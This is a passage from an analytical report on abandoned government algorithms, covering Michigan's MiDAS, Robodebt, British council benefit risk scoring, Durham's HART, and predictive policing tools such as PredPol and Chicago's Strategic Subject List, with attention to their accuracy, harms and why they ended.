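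*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports a somewhat lower reversal rate for the full review. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone. If these include the first 22,427, it reversed about 74 percent of the rest. It also reversed 44 percent of another 22,589 findings, in cases that MiDAS had raised and then passed to an investigator. The lower rate for these cases suggests that having an investigator helped, but they may already have differed from the cases decided by computer alone.

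A reversed finding did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In most reversals, the agency said, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in one batch of cases in which staff had been involved, only 5 percent of the reversals were for lack of any overpayment. The agency owed refunds in 13 percent, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. So "93 percent wrong" fairly describes the fraud findings examined in the first review but not the underlying debts, although a false finding of intent was still serious because the penalties were so large.

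Refunds totaled about $20.8 million. A federal lawsuit had ended in February 2017 with an agreement that made binding the reforms, which included staff review and a way to assign wages to particular weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state fought the case twice to the Michigan Supreme Court. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that in April 2019 the court limited the class to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015. In July 2022 the court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, which includes notice and a hearing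 before the state takes property. The state agreed to settle that October. In January 2024 a judge approved the $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The review had covered 49,910 people. Some claimants sued agency leaders personally in federal court. In June 2023 a divided panel sharply criticised the system but ruled that the case against the officials should not go to trial, according to Ferguson (2023) in *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*.

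### Why the systems kept running

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Automated findings begin | July 2015 (pilots), September 2016 (full online version) | October 2013 |
| Earliest sign of trouble | November 2014: lawyers advise DSS that averaging conflicts with the law | Before August 2014: officials should have known of a data problem |
| Documented harm | December 2016: newspapers report false debts | December 2014: agency wrongly accuses Bauserman |
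| Automated findings end | November 2019 | August 2015 |
| State reveals the scale | May 2020: government promises refunds | December 2016: agency reports 93 percent reversed |
| Last class settlement approved | June 2026 | January 2024 |

Australia took almost three years to stop Robodebt after the harm became public, and five years after the first legal advice. In Michigan, the automatic fraud findings lasted 22 months. Government Technology reports that officials there should have known about the data problem for more than a year before they stopped the findings.

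Money was part of the reason Australia kept Robodebt running. The 2015 budget included $1.7 billion in expected savings over five years from a package of measures, most of it from Robodebt, and the Royal Commission described a "pervasive sense of pressure" on senior officials to find savings. But while the scheme was still running, it became apparent that it would never save that much. By then ministers had publicly defended it as lawful, and stopping would have opened the way to refund claims. That probably mattered as much as the original savings target. The evidence from Michigan is thinner. MIRS News Service reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown and that people linked the growth to MiDAS. This gave the agency a financial interest in fraud findings, but it doesn't prove that officials kept the system going for the money.

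Making people disprove the claims against them also hid the errors. Both agencies treated silence as confirmation, so a letter that never arrived could become a debt or a fraud finding and look like a success for the software. The fewer people the letters reached, the more overpayments each system seemed to find, so officials who judged it by the number of debts raised would have seen nothing wrong.

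Appeals could have exposed this, but few people appealed. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7 percent of the total, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. The agency's own review later reversed about 70 percent of those. Deadlines could also be an obstacle. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, a claimant had to go to a higher court to overturn a ruling that she was too late to challenge the agency's findings. In Australia, tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of Robodebt errors, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter on automation in social services. Even a successful appeal changed only one person's debt, because DHS didn't apply the reasoning to anyone else.

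### Fixed rules and machine learning

Neither system learned from data. Robodebt's central step was a division, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed logic trees that people had written. Their error rates so aren't evidence of how often a trained model would misjudge people, or of how much bias it would pick up from past cases, as Rotterdam's did. Nobody seems to have trained a model on the results of DHS's old manual reviews, though it might have learned which mismatches usually had an innocent explanation.

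The procedure around the software could produce false debts even with a machine-learning model. If an agency treats an unanswered letter as proof of a debt, people who have moved house will get false debts however the software selected them. Adding staff doesn't fix every problem either. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that a lawyer was still getting daily calls about problems with MiDAS, six years after the agency had brought people back into fraud decisions.

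*The Automated Welfare State* borrows a ranking in which the risks of AI rise from recognising patterns to sorting people to predicting what they will do. Robodebt does not fit that ranking well, because it did enormous damage without predicting anything. DHS could have explained the averaging in a sentence or two, but the debts were not easy to contest because the notices did not explain how DHS had calculated them.

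## British systems that ended with little announcement: council benefit checks and Durham's custody tool

Around 2020, British councils gave up a system for deciding how closely to check benefit claims, and the police in Durham, in north-east England, gave up one for predicting reoffending. Courts, a state review and a Royal Commission established what was wrong with Robodebt and MiDAS, but nobody made comparable findings about these two systems. Outsiders know how they ended mostly from council papers, journalists and replies to information requests.

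### How councils sorted claims by risk

British councils administer housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay rent, and reductions in council tax, a local property tax. Claimants have to prove facts such as their identity and income. In April 2012 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let all councils vary the amount of proof they required through *risk-based verification* (RBV), according to DWP's *Local Authority Insight Survey*. RBV was voluntary for councils, and DWP's job centres and pension service already used it for parts of some claims.

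Software, usually from a private supplier, gave each claim a risk score based on 40 or 50 variables and put it in one of three groups. Redden and colleagues describe what DWP expected of each:

- **Low risk:** only essential checks, such as proof of identity.
- **Medium risk:** the same original documents that the council had previously asked of everyone.
- **High risk:** more documents, and further checks of the council's choosing, such as a credit reference check or a home visit.

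According to *Annex 2* (2020), a critique by the privacy campaign group medConfidential, an officer could move a claim to a higher-risk group with a senior colleague's approval, but never to a lower one, and claimants could not appeal. Suppliers kept their calculations confidential, so officers, like claimants, often didn't know why a claim was high risk.

DWP wanted RBV to be "cost neutral", which meant that councils should move staff time to risky claims instead of cutting it. According to figures medConfidential takes from West Norfolk's council papers, 55 percent of claims were in the low-risk group, 25 percent in the medium-risk group and 20 percent in the high-risk group. Three quarters of the checking went to the high-risk group and the rest to the medium-risk group. If 100 claims used to take an hour each to check and the total time stayed the same, the 25 medium-risk claims would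 still take an hour each, while the 20 high-risk claims would share 75 hours, or 3 hours 45 minutes each. High-risk claimants face the extra checking that low-risk claimants avoid, so it matters a great deal whether the software has sorted them correctly.

### Why councils gave it up

Bristol City Council used RBV from October 2014 to September 2020. Its review, which Redden and colleagues quote, found that RBV had not reduced staff workload as expected or made processing much faster. DWP's cost-neutral rule may explain the missing savings. But the extra time spent on high-risk claims was meant to catch fraud, and the council found "very few fraudulent cases" that way. By then it could also check earnings, pensions and most benefits directly against government records. Bristol therefore stopped scoring claimants but kept automated checks of particular facts, so this was partly a replacement.

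Meanwhile Universal Credit, a national benefit that DWP pays, was replacing housing benefit for most people of working age. Councils got fewer new claims, and many of the remaining ones were complicated. Harrow Council in London noted in an equality assessment that RBV normally rated claims from people in supported or temporary housing as medium or high risk. RBV saves time only on low-risk claims, so it became less useful to Harrow as the simple claims disappeared. The council withdrew it in 2020.

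The RBV service that North Tyneside Council bought from TransUnion, a credit reference company, gave no reason for rating a claim as high risk, and in most cases staff couldn't find one. The council concluded that it had delayed claims when it had no reason to withhold payment, according to ITPro's *Automated software proves faulty for councils*. By contrast, *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports no evidence that algorithms in welfare and social care had harmed claimants or cost them money. The regulator understood that staff had meaningful involvement before any final decision on entitlement. Even if that is so, a delay can harm a claimant before an official makes the right decision.

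Gedling Borough Council, near Nottingham, cancelled RBV on 15 June 2021 after its supplier, TransUnion, wrote that it would close the service on 1 October because falling housing benefit claims had made it unprofitable (Gedling Borough Council, 2021). The council considered another supplier and a system of its own but chose neither, saving £15,805 a year. ITPro reports that about 70 councils besides North Tyneside had used TransUnion. Some may have left before 2021, but any still using it had to stop or switch to another system. TransUnion's withdrawal may have ended more uses of RBV than the councils' own doubts did.

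Other councils kept using RBV. Ealing, in London, had used it since 2012 and approved a revised policy in April 2023, according to Open Council Network's *Risk Based Valuation Policy* (2023). Herefordshire approved a policy for 2024/25, according to Open Government Network's *Housing Benefit Risk Based Verification Policy* (2023).

### How the council endings came to light

In August 2020, the month the Home Office stopped using its visa tool, The Guardian revealed that about 20 councils had stopped using an algorithm to detect fraudulent welfare claims, according to The Next Web's *Will the UK's housebuilding algorithm join the government's growing AI graveyard* (2020). That October, the newspaper found through information requests that 100 of 229 councils had used or were using automated decision programs, the law firm Burges Salmon reports. The share of councils that stopped may not be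 one in five, because the October count may include other kinds of software and the August count may have missed some councils that had stopped.

British public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer an information request. In *Request 7690*, somebody asked South Cambridgeshire District Council whether it used RBV and, if it had recently cancelled a contract, when it had done so, who the supplier was and what the service had cost. The council answered that it did not use RBV. Anyone who wanted this information for the whole country had to send the same questions to hundreds of councils.

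Bristol, Harrow and Gedling all published papers giving their reasons at about the time they stopped, so none of the three abandoned its system quietly. But each paper was on one council's website among other committee business, and few claimants had any reason to look for it, especially if they didn't know they had been scored. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found that councils had secretly given 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*.

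Redden and colleagues give reasons for only three of the 20 or so councils that stopped, so the date and cause remain unclear for most of them. It is also unclear how much fraud RBV detected across the country, or whether it wrongly flagged some groups of claimants more often than others.

### Sorting people in custody in Durham

Durham Constabulary, the local police force, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with statisticians at Cambridge University. It tested HART in 2013 and began using it in mid-2016 to help officers choose people for Checkpoint, a four-month programme for some of those under arrest. People who completed Checkpoint avoided prosecution. HART predicted what each person would do over the next two years:

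- **High risk:** commit a serious new offence.
- **Moderate risk:** commit a new offence, but not a serious one.
- **Low risk:** commit no new offence.

Only people in the moderate group could join Checkpoint.

HART was a *random forest*, a set of 509 decision trees. Each tree voted for one of the three groups, and the group with the most votes became the prediction. HART's developers used records of about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, with 34 facts about each. Of these facts, 29 mostly concerned the person's criminal history. The others were age, gender, two forms of home postcode and the number of police intelligence reports on the person. The program built each tree from a different random sample of the records and considered only a random selection of the facts at each branch, so the trees tend to make different mistakes.

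HART's developers considered it worse to underestimate the risk from a dangerous person than to overestimate the risk from a harmless one, so they weighted the model to make about two overestimates for every underestimate. This may protect the public, but someone who belonged in the moderate group and was classed as high risk lost the chance to join Checkpoint and was more likely to face a charge. HART used only Durham's own records, and officers could overrule it if they knew something those records didn't include.

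The postcodes were the most disputed part of the data. One of the two postcode inputs was the first four characters of the home postcode, which usually cover a large area. A 2017 study of HART warned that this could create a feedback loop. If the police concentrated on postcodes with high scores, they would make more arrests there, and the next version of the model, trained on those arrests, would rate those postcodes as dangerous.

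In 2018 Big Brother Watch revealed that the force had also used Mosaic, a set of household profiles from the credit company Experian. The profiles had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", according to *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, an article by the campaign group Fair Trials. The developers had deliberately left out race, but a profile called "Asian Heritage" reintroduced some of that information. According to Redden and colleagues, a project leader said the force stopped using Mosaic data in 2018, and Wired reported that it had also removed the four-character postcode.

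### How accurate HART was

The force told Fair Trials that it had used HART on 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, some of them more than once. HART made 12,262 predictions of moderate risk, 7,111 of low risk and 3,292 of high risk. These add up to 22,665, 400 more than the total Fair Trials gives, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake.

Published accuracy figures for HART vary widely. In the 2013 trial, 98 percent of low-risk and 88 percent of high-risk predictions were right, according to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. Members of a 2019 citizens' jury discussed an overall figure of 62 percent, and Fair Trials quotes 53.8 percent from a later study. If low-risk and high-risk predictions had stayed as accurate as in the trial, then given the mix of predictions in actual use, an overall accuracy of 53.8 percent would mean that fewer than one in five moderate-risk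 predictions were right. Either HART became much less accurate or, more likely, the early figures measured something less demanding.

HART sorted people into three risk groups, so random guessing with equal odds would be right a third of the time. Fair Trials is therefore wrong to compare the tool's 53.8 percent accuracy to flipping a coin. A tougher comparison would be to label everyone moderate risk, which needs no software. The accuracy of that method would equal the share of people who went on to commit only a less serious offence. Without knowing that share, we can't tell whether 53.8 percent was any good.

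HART and custody sergeants forecast the same people's behaviour during a two-year pilot. Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART was only marginally more accurate than the sergeants. In early results, officers avoided extreme forecasts and chose "moderate" 63.5 percent of the time. They agreed with HART in 56.2 percent of cases.

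### How Durham stopped

HART's development was unusually open for a police algorithm. The people behind it published research on its weaknesses, gave evidence to Parliament and wrote a checklist for other forces. In August 2020 a member of the force's staff won an award for validating the tool, according to Police Oracle's *Police staff manager wins award for work on risk assessment tool*. The force's information office told Redden and colleagues that the force dropped HART in September 2020, but they couldn't find out why. However, the figures the force gave Fair Trials run to 2021, so officers may have kept using HART for a few months after the decision, or one of the replies may have been wrong.

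The force later explained, apparently in 2022, that it had stopped because of "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" to meet ethical and legal standards. This is plausible, since the first version was trained on arrests made no later than 2012, and each new version needed fresh checks. A marginal improvement on the sergeants' judgement would hardly justify much expense. Because the force did not announce its decision promptly, this was a quiet abandonment.

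| System | Last use | First known public record of the end | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBV, North Tyneside | 2019 or earlier | Council report and press coverage, 2019 | Unknown |
| RBV, Harrow | 2020 | Council papers, early 2020 | Little or none |
| RBV, Bristol | September 2020 | Cabinet paper, 1 September 2020 | Little or none |
| RBV, Gedling | June 2021 | Decision notice, 15 June 2021 | None |
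| HART | September 2020, or 2021 | Force's explanation, apparently 2022 | At least 15 months if use ended in September 2020 |

Anyone could have sent Durham an information request about HART sooner, but they would first have had to suspect that Durham had stopped using it. It is still unclear how many people entered Checkpoint or faced charges after an assessment, and whether officers told them about HART.

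### What the transparency rules would show now

The British government launched its algorithmic transparency standard, the basis of the national register, in November 2021. In 2024 it made records compulsory for central departments but kept them voluntary for councils and police forces. If every council using RBV had contributed a record, claimants could have learned that the software existed and roughly how it worked. Journalists could also have counted the councils using it without writing to each one, and compared the 20 or so that stopped with the total.

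The rules do less to reveal when a team stops using a tool, because teams don't have to report that they have stopped or explain why. Even if Durham had listed HART in the register, it could have left the entry unchanged after September 2020, and readers would have assumed that officers were still using the tool. Someone would still have had to ask the force when and why it stopped.

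## Predictive policing in Los Angeles, Chicago and elsewhere

Durham's HART scored people whom officers had already arrested. Other police forces, especially in the United States, have used software to choose where to patrol or whom to watch before anyone reports a crime. Some tools mark small areas on a map where a crime such as car theft is most likely during the next shift. Others score people by their chance of committing a violent crime or becoming the victim of one. A wrong score can stay with a person for years, while a wrong forecast about a place may waste twenty minutes of an officer's time and bring residents some unwanted attention.

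### How PredPol chose its boxes

PredPol, short for "predictive policing", became the best-known tool for predicting places. Its model comes from the study of earthquakes, as Mohler, Short and colleagues explain in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while. A burglary does something similar, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. The model divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and calculates the expected rate of crime in each square *n* at time *t*:

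λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's long-run background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each one raises the rate by θω at first, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. Each crime leads to θ further crimes on average.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary the rate triples to 0.03 a day, and a week later it has fallen to about 0.02. Even at the peak, the chance of a crime there during a 12-hour shift is about 1.5 percent.

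Nobody can observe which crimes triggered which, so the program estimates this. It starts from a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates, for every pair of crimes in a square, the probability that the earlier one triggered the later one. It uses these probabilities to compute better values and repeats this until the values settle. In Los Angeles, the program did this every morning with the past year's crime reports and listed the 20 highest-ranked squares for each shift. Officers got a printed map and visited the squares when they weren't answering calls. Although the program recalculated the rankings daily, 62 percent of the listed squares in one division were still in the same place after 30 days.

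As with HART's postcodes, patrols can distort the data used for the next forecast. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a month, and the software sends extra patrols to one of them. If officers notice 20 percent of the offences there but only 10 percent in the other, the records will show 20 offences and 10, and the software will estimate twice as much drug crime in the patrolled neighbourhood. The problem is smaller for stolen cars, which owners report wherever the police are, and by 2019 Los Angeles used PredPol only for car theft and theft from vehicles. Patrols can also cause the opposite error if they prevent crime in a box, because the model doesn't account for their effect and will underestimate the risk there without them.

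Even without such a loop, the forecasts reproduce any unevenness in crime reports. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites the outlet's earlier finding that PredPol disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. However, a follow-up to the Los Angeles trial found no significant difference in the share of arrests that involved minorities when officers used the software's map.

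### The Los Angeles field trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the model in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day a crime analyst and the model separately chose boxes, and officers received one of the two resulting maps at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know the maps were being compared. The trial covered 510 days.

The algorithm clearly predicted crime better than the analysts did. Its boxes contained 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles on days when officers followed its map, while the analysts' boxes contained 2.2 percent on days when officers followed theirs. In one division, the researchers also checked each method on days when officers were following the other map, so that patrols could not affect the result. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 percent of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1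 percent, while random boxes would have contained about 1 percent. The analysts also needed up to two hours a day to draw their maps.

Mohler and colleagues tested whether the patrols prevented crime by comparing each division's daily crime count with the minutes officers had spent in the boxes. On algorithm days, an extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, this comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent of the 58 expected without the patrols. The estimate for analyst days was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

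The 7.4 percent figure is much less secure than the forecasting result because patrol minutes, unlike the maps, were not randomly assigned. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they had less time on days with many crimes. That could make crime look lower on days with more patrolling, even if the visits had no effect.

Comparing algorithm days with analyst days avoids this problem, and the difference almost disappears. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. The estimates suggest that the algorithm prevented twice as much crime as the analysts did. That would produce a gap of about 20 crimes, which chance could easily obscure in a trial this small. The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a benefit over the analysts.

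The study has nevertheless been well received. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a database of policing research, rates it "Very Rigorous; Effective". Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) point out in *Predictions put into practice* that the study's authors included developers of predictive policing software. Some separate evidence suggests that the patrols work. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021) used quirks in how a large urban police force applied its prediction boxes to isolate the effect of the extra patrols, and found that they reduced serious property crime. But patrols in boxes drawn by an analyst might have the same effect.

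Everyday use also probably did not resemble the trial, in which officers stayed about 20 minutes per stop. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in the vehicle-tracking data for January 2019. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute, so in most cases officers were probably just driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The department's two systems for measuring time in boxes recorded 3,877 hours and 901 hours for the same area in the same year. The inspector general concluded that the data could not show whether PredPol reduced crime.

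### Shreveport and Plainfield

In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tried a prediction model of their own. The model estimated each block's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month and coloured it orange above 40 percent and red above 60 percent. Three districts sent officers on overtime to the coloured blocks, and three others sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND, an American research institute, found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts that used the model.

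The experiment covered only six districts, so it could have missed a real effect, and the police didn't carry it out as planned. The monthly meetings to agree on a common strategy never took place, and the hours devoted to the programme fell by more than 60 percent. In the first four months, while the effort was high, property crime in two of the districts fell by 35 percent compared with their controls. These districts had a dedicated sergeant and put two officers in each car, so the model may have contributed little to the drop. RAND also suggests that the predictions may not have added enough to an ordinary crime map to matter.

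Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol. Its officials say they never used the software to direct patrols. This made Plainfield a good place to check the forecasts, because no patrols sent in response could have prevented the predicted crimes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift.

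The success rate in Plainfield could hardly have been high, because only 336 crimes of the predicted types were reported in that period. Even if every one had matched a different prediction, the rate would have been 1.4 percent. In the Los Angeles trial, where the algorithm beat the analysts, crimes occurred in a little under 1 percent of its boxes. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which in Plainfield was 34 out of 336, or 10 percent. The Markup judges this slightly better than picking locations at random. It had no analyst's forecasts for comparison, so its check can't show whether Plainfield's officers would have done better on their own.

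In a 2019 thesis, a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, wrote that many officers believed their experience led them to predictions similar to the software's. When the department complained, the company that made the software warned that it might not work well in places with little crime.

### Points for people in Los Angeles

Los Angeles also ran LASER, the Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration Program. It was named by analogy with laser surgery because the police were meant to remove violent offenders from a neighbourhood with little harm to the people around them. One part picked "LASER Zones" from maps of gun crime, and the other, the Chronic Offender Program, scored people. LASER began in one area in 2011 and was in use in 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018.

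The score was simple enough to work out by hand. A person got 5 points for each of these that applied:

- membership of a gang
- being on parole or probation
- a previous arrest with a handgun
- a violent crime on their record

Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added 1 point. A gang member on probation with a handgun arrest and four such contacts would score 19. From 2017, every recent violent-crime arrest and every recent incident involving a gun added 5 points. Each area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers and give officers a bulletin on each person with their photograph, address and vehicle.

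This could also create a feedback loop. Officers who looked out for people on the list would have more contacts with them, and a contact could raise a person's score. The department told the inspector general that only contacts connected with a gun counted, but none of the documents it supplied defined "contact".

In practice, selection was haphazard. Five of the eight areas that the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General visited accepted informal referrals from officers, and two didn't use the points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among the 255 people with a detailed breakdown, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime. When officers tried to check on someone on the list, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time.

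The research firm that helped design LASER credited it with reducing homicides in its first area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But this was one area in one year, and homicide counts that small vary a lot. The inspector general's comparison for 2017 to 2018 covered only the zones, where violent crime fell by 5 percent, compared with 4 percent in the rest of the same areas. Up to a third of the police time recorded in the zones in 2018 came from cars parked at police buildings.

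### Chicago's list

The Chicago police began scoring people in 2012, with $3.8 million in federal grants and a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The Strategic Subject List was meant to identify the people most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The first version counted how many of the people arrested with a person had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims one step further away, who had been arrested with one of those people. Each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. For some people the estimate was thousands of times the general public's risk, which the developers considered unreliable, so they capped the multiplier at 500.

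In March 2013 the Chicago police gave district commanders a list of 426 people but little guidance on what to do about them. Saunders and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the presentations they observed at police management meetings didn't mention the list. To measure its effect, they compared the people on it with people who were not, weighted to match in age, criminal record and other respects. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers think some officers probably used the list to find suspects. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling faster than the long-term trend.

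The study covered only the first version. When RAND published it, the police replied that they were already using the fifth, which nobody had evaluated. Later versions used a person's own history, such as age at latest arrest and arrests for violence, and scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for speeding. Gunshot victims who had never been arrested could not have a score. By July 2018, 399,412 people had one.

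Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and justice, described the scores as recalculated every day. But the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reported that the police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. The model also treated an arrest as proof of guilt, even if a court had acquitted the person. One district commander thought that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, although the police had confirmed only 16 percent as members. The police could use the scores to choose whom to warn, and a person who had received a warning could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

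### How the programmes ended

The Los Angeles police suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, after civil liberties groups criticised it at a public meeting. The inspector general's review followed in March 2019. In April, within eight months of the suspension, the police chief, Michel Moore, told the Police Commission in a memo that he would scrap the programme (Police Magazine, 2019). The stated reasons matched the published criticism. The department would keep its place-based strategies but rework them, according to Courthouse News.

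A year later, in April 2020, Moore also ended PredPol. He cited a budget squeezed by the pandemic and projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, credited public pressure. The inspector general had noted in 2019 that the department was getting PredPol for free. If Moore and the inspector general were both right, the police were facing a new bill for a tool whose effect they had not been able to demonstrate. That makes the budget explanation more believable, but it also suggests that a tool with proven results might have survived.

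In Chicago the federal grant did run out, on 30 September 2019, and the police shut the programme down on 1 November. They had no plan to pay for it themselves and had not received the algorithm from the university. The public learned of the shutdown in January 2020 from the inspector general's advisory. The Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions 'Strategic Subject List'* (2020) reported that the list had been "quietly put out to pasture", which is accurate unless the police had announced the shutdown themselves. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, pointed to years of criticism and to the study showing no benefit. But both had been public since 2016, and the police kept scoring people for another three years, so the end of the grant was probably the deciding factor.

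The German state of Baden-Württemberg abandoned a prediction tool, PRECOBS, without any comparable scandal. Like PredPol, it was based on burglars' tendency to return to the same area. When a burglary looked professional and happened in an area with a history of quick repeats, the software raised an alert for the surrounding streets for about a week. The state began testing it in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in autumn 2015. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg evaluated the first six months and concluded that any effect on burglary was probably moderate and hard to establish. The state extended the trial but dropped the software in 2019, saying it had too little data for reliable forecasts. Burglary was falling across Germany at the time, so there were fewer cases to base forecasts on and the police had less reason to want the software.

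| Programme | End | Reason given | Documented weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASER, scoring of people | Suspended August 2018, ended April 2019 | The review and public criticism | Inconsistent selection, no reliable data on effect |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | April 2020 | Budget | Mostly very short visits, no reliable data on effect |
| PredPol, Plainfield | About January 2019 | Little used, doubts about accuracy | Anticipated 10 percent of relevant crimes |
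| Strategic Subject List | November 2019 | None announced | Outdated scores, no effect on victimisation in the pilot |
| PRECOBS, Baden-Württemberg | 2019 | Too little data | Effect hard to establish |

The police had not shown in any of these cases that the tool reduced crime, but that alone seldom ended its use quickly. Los Angeles used PredPol for about nine years and dropped it in 2020, when money became tight.

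### What survived

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and increasingly sold software for managing patrols. It offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated predictions, and San Ramon chose the cheapest. The company closed at the end of 2023 without posting a notice on its website. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, hired its engineers and moved its customers to its own patrol product, ResourceRouter. According to The Markup, SoundThinking said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. But in 2018 it had bought HunchLab, another program for predicting where crimes would happen, so the customers didn't necessarily give up prediction when Geolitica closed.

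Los Angeles replaced PredPol with what it called "data-informed community-focused policing", which still uses crime data to choose places for attention. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers at Rutgers University linked crime to features of the landscape and found that many assaults happened in vacant lots. Community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces, a measure that doesn't require patrols.

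Britain is expanding its use of crime prediction. In February 2025, Amnesty International counted 32 British police forces that had used software to predict where crime would happen and 11 that had used it to predict people's behaviour, though some, like Durham, had since stopped. That August the government announced £4 million for prototypes of an interactive crime map of England and Wales. It asked for the prototypes by April 2026 and wants a working map by 2030 that forecasts where knife crime and other offences are likely. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether official data could identify people at risk of committing murder, in a project it described as research only.

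Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts that are only about places, so a tool like PRECOBS could return.

### One product, many police forces

Johnson and colleagues count each product as one system, so in their count PredPol was abandoned by 2018 at the latest. Kent Police in England dropped it that year, after about five years, because the force could not show that the forecasts had reduced crime. Los Angeles and dozens of other forces were still using it at the time. Counting PredPol as abandoned only when the product itself disappeared would also give one abandonment, but five years later.

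Kent, Plainfield, Elgin and Los Angeles each decided to stop using the product, and a single entry would hide those separate decisions. The forces that kept using it until the company closed lost it because of a decision by the supplier, as Gedling Borough Council did with its benefit checks. Those that moved to ResourceRouter belong under replacement.

Counting each force's use separately can mislead too. Suppose a register lists 100 police systems, and 30 of the entries are different forces' uses of the same product. If the supplier closes, all 30 end in the same year, and the annual abandonment rate is at least 30 percent. The next year it may be close to zero. A forecaster who treated the 30 endings as independent would be far too confident, because one event caused them all. A register can still count each force's use if it also records the product and the cause of each ending, so that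 anyone can group related endings.

Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in June 2020. Some cities banned facial recognition before their police had used it, but Santa Cruz police had used PredPol's software until 2017. The ban made that earlier stop permanent, so it should not count as a second abandonment.

Plainfield is harder to classify. It paid for the software and supplied it with data, and a former sergeant claimed on the company's website to have trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Department officials say the software never directed a patrol. If they are right, Plainfield abandoned a system it had bought but never deployed, and a register that recorded only contracts would have listed the system as in use.

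## Child-welfare screening: tools dropped in Illinois and Oregon, and one kept in Allegheny County

Nearly all the systems described so far have ended, but it is hard to tell why, because any weakness they shared may be just as common among tools that governments kept. Child protection allows a comparison, because several American agencies adopted similar tools within a few years of one another, and one of those tools is apparently still in use after ten years.

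In the United States, hotline staff decide whether to *screen in* a report of suspected child abuse or neglect, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. A child may die after a report is screened out, but a needless investigation can frighten a family and may lead to a separation. Screening tools give staff a risk score to help them decide. By 2022, agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered such tools and at least 11 had deployed them, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) count cited in the Associated Press article *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*.

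### Illinois and the 90 percent scores

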